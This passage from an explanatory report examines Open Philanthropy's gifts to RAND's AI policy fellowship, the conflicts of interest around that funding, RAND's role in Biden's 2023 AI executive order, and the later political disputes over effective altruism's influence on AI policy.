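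Hiday said RAND had reviewed the seat for conflicts of interest, and he called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". That addresses the suspicion that Matheny stood to make money, but not the problem of divided loyalty. Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to an explanation from Anthropic quoted in a comment under Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). The October 2023 gift and President Biden's executive order on AI both came during his few months as a trustee. Senator Ted Cruz wrongly described him as a current trustee in a September 2024 letter from the Senate Commerce Committee.

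Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended most of the gifts that supported the fellowship, was one of Anthropic's four directors when Politico published its article. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. But directors have legal duties to a company whether or not they own shares, so the overlap was more than a matter of appearances. Muehlhauser later left the board to focus on Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. The discussion under Stein-Perlman's post suggests he left around May 2024. If so, he was still a director when he recommended the April 2024 gift, but not when he recommended the one in May 2025.

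Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had money at stake because he took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. He told Politico that any returns would go back into his philanthropy, and Levine called it "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were acting for financial gain. In 2025 Moskovitz moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner. The transfer supports his account of his motives, though RAND had already received most of the known gifts.

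### Alstott's licensing proposal

On April 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott, who became TASP's founding director, emailed a detailed proposal for AI licensing to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar established. Alstott wanted Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI by requiring companies to obtain licences. He wrote that he had already shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties.

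Alstott told the recipients that the document was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it and his name off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted privacy because the proposal wasn't final. That may be true, but the proposal had reached 40 congressional staffers and could already affect legislation.

The email was sent in the same month as Open Philanthropy's first gift for the fellowship. The proposal was so detailed and so widely shared by April 19 that work on it probably began before the money arrived. It seems more likely that Open Philanthropy chose to support people who already shared its concerns than that its gift led to the proposal. Matheny also recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post.

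Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing regime would entrench the biggest companies because only some companies could cope with it. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would help smaller rivals by putting special costs on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Politico reported that many experts disputed this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Clark's position makes it harder to argue that RAND's people were promoting licensing on Anthropic's behalf.

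### The Horizon fellowship is a different programme

The sharpest ethical objections in Politico's article were about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that started with nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy. Horizon pays the salaries of fellows who work for other organisations, including congressional offices, whereas RAND's fellows work for RAND.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He also objected to their drafting legislation or educating lawmakers on those issues. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who backed the fellows.

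Stretton's objection doesn't apply to people employed at RAND, because any congressional office they brief knows that the advice comes from outside, whereas a Horizon fellow works as part of the staff. The objection would apply if a RAND fellow went to work in Congress while RAND or another donor kept paying the salary, but no source shows that this happened. Skaggs's concern applies in a weaker form, because an outsider can't tell which fellows the discretionary gifts paid for.

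The programmes do overlap. RAND has hosted Horizon fellows, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that host organisations direct fellows' work.

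Horizon and Open Philanthropy also deny screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued "ideological diversity". No similar document is known for RAND's fellowship.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

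Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Among other things, it required large AI developers and cloud providers to share safety tests, according to Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped write the executive order on AI. The story relied on an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, Best of AI's summary of the article. Cruz wrote in his letter that, by Politico's account, Alstott and other RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which covers AI safety and security. He also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony the month before. This overlap is consistent with RAND having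 had a large part in the order, although RAND and the White House could also have drawn on the same ideas.

RAND did not deny taking part. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports that Hiday described sharing research and expertise with policymakers as a normal part of RAND's work. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* reports that a spokesperson said in 2025 that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had given technical help when policymakers asked for it. Matheny had told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND analyses "informed" a major executive action due the following week. His statement and the spokesperson's can both be true if his staff did the work.

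The remaining disagreement is over whether RAND was the first to recommend key provisions or just helped officials with their own priorities. According to Liberty Nation, an AI researcher told Politico that RAND had recommended them first and had thereby become an "influence operation". RAND's reply that it was answering requests doesn't settle this, because an official who asks for help can be given the first draft of a policy.

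No known source shows that a fellow worked on the order. Cruz asked RAND to name, by September 27, 2024, any fellows who had, but no public reply identifies one. RAND was still inviting applications for the fellowship in mid-2023, so few fellows could have started by the time the White House was writing the order. One or two might have helped, since fellows could spend some of their time on policy analysis. President Trump revoked the order within days of returning to office in January 2025.

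### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Republican critics later widened their focus from RAND's part in one order to the movement behind its funding. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruists. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) traced the charge to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimated spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, argued that some wealthy people's belief in a risk does not make it less serious.

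*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". The administration's main complaint was that safety rules would help China overtake the United States. This is almost the reverse of the 2023 charge that the rules would protect leading American AI companies, although both could be true if a rule slowed the whole industry but hurt smaller firms most. Neither Sacks nor Michael presented new evidence about RAND in these reports.

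Documents that the Washington Examiner published in April 2026 show that Matheny, while working in the White House, hired Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the federal government reimbursed the university. Buchanan said he followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that both Biden and Trump had hired AI experts this way. The documents support the view that Matheny recruited from organisations with Open Philanthropy money, but all of this happened before he joined RAND. The Washington Examiner cautioned that such ties don't prove that donors dictated anyone's views.

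### Did the donor dictate findings?

There is no public example of Open Philanthropy changing a RAND conclusion or blocking a RAND report. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023) reports that some RAND employees raised concerns internally that RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruist ideas into policy. That is a serious worry about RAND's independence, but it is not a claim that a donor edited the research.

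The closest allegation concerns another institution, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, told Politico that her superiors there had pressed staff to present issues as catastrophic to win future Open Philanthropy grants. The center said that its work was not directed at existential threats and that its work on large-scale biological dangers long predated Open Philanthropy's first grant, according to Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. In Connell's account, the managers applied this pressure without any instruction from Open Philanthropy.

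RAND could face the same temptation, and rules against donor interference may not stop staff from guessing what a donor wants. Critics may also be reluctant to speak openly. Several researchers asked Politico not to name them because they feared retaliation, including the loss of funding. The lack of public evidence is therefore only partly reassuring.

### Did the money decide which questions RAND studied?

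Open Philanthropy's money must have influenced RAND's AI policy work to some extent. Open Philanthropy classed its main gifts for the fellowship as work on potential risks from advanced AI. Politico's reporter Brendan Bordelon told Schreckinger that the donor's money often came with few conditions beyond the area it wanted people to study. Fellows could choose their own topics, but someone who wanted to work on copyright or racial bias would probably have been a poor fit for a center for technology and security.

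The critics mainly feared that this money would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing. Raji listed bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, warned that Congress has little attention to spare for technology and might act only once. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said few people were pressing him to regulate bias in facial recognition. These are good reasons to worry about lopsided funding, even if every study it pays for is sound.

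RAND also addressed AI's present harms. In his letter, Cruz criticises a 2024 RAND paper on generative AI and misinformation, and Fox News noted RAND's warnings about people using chatbots for mental health support. Hiday argued that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Gifts on top of RAND's existing budget make that easier, but lawmakers still have limited time to consider the research.

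The case for studying catastrophic risks also looks stronger than it did in 2023, when some critics called them science fiction. According to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were giving loud public warnings by September 2026, and a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, had made a similar argument to Politico about pandemics. He said people once derided the organisation's pandemic work as speculative, but when COVID arrived, the organisation wished it had done more sooner.

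### Did the money shape who entered the field?

Open Philanthropy's influence is clearest in training, because its gifts helped launch a programme for new policy analysts. TASP's alumni went on to government, AI companies and other think tanks, so the effects could outlast those of any single report.

Matheny had argued for this route to influence before he came to RAND. In a 2017 speech he told effective altruists that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. He also recommended working from outside government, through contractors and think tanks. A former Defense Department official told Fox News that Matheny had since been deliberately placing people who shared his fears about AI. RAND replied that Matheny valued a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

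In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Muehlhauser credited most of the concrete progress on worst-case AI risks to dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples of progress included export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) is harsher, arguing that money for AI safety supports a self-selecting community through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. It puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for long-term and existential risks at nearly $490 million, out of roughly $840 million in total. At that scale, one funder's interests can affect which careers in AI policy look possible, even if the funder never asks applicants what they believe.

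Defenders reply that someone has to train technical experts for government. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told Politico that government offices should ideally have permanent technical experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. He also said he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. RAND's fellowship meets the same need, and a candidate without savings or a government job could hardly do a year of independent research unpaid.

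RAND has not published an account of how it chose fellows, so it is unknown whether it favoured applicants who shared Open Philanthropy's concerns. The known fellows came from varied professions, but it is hard to tell from their careers what they believed when they applied.
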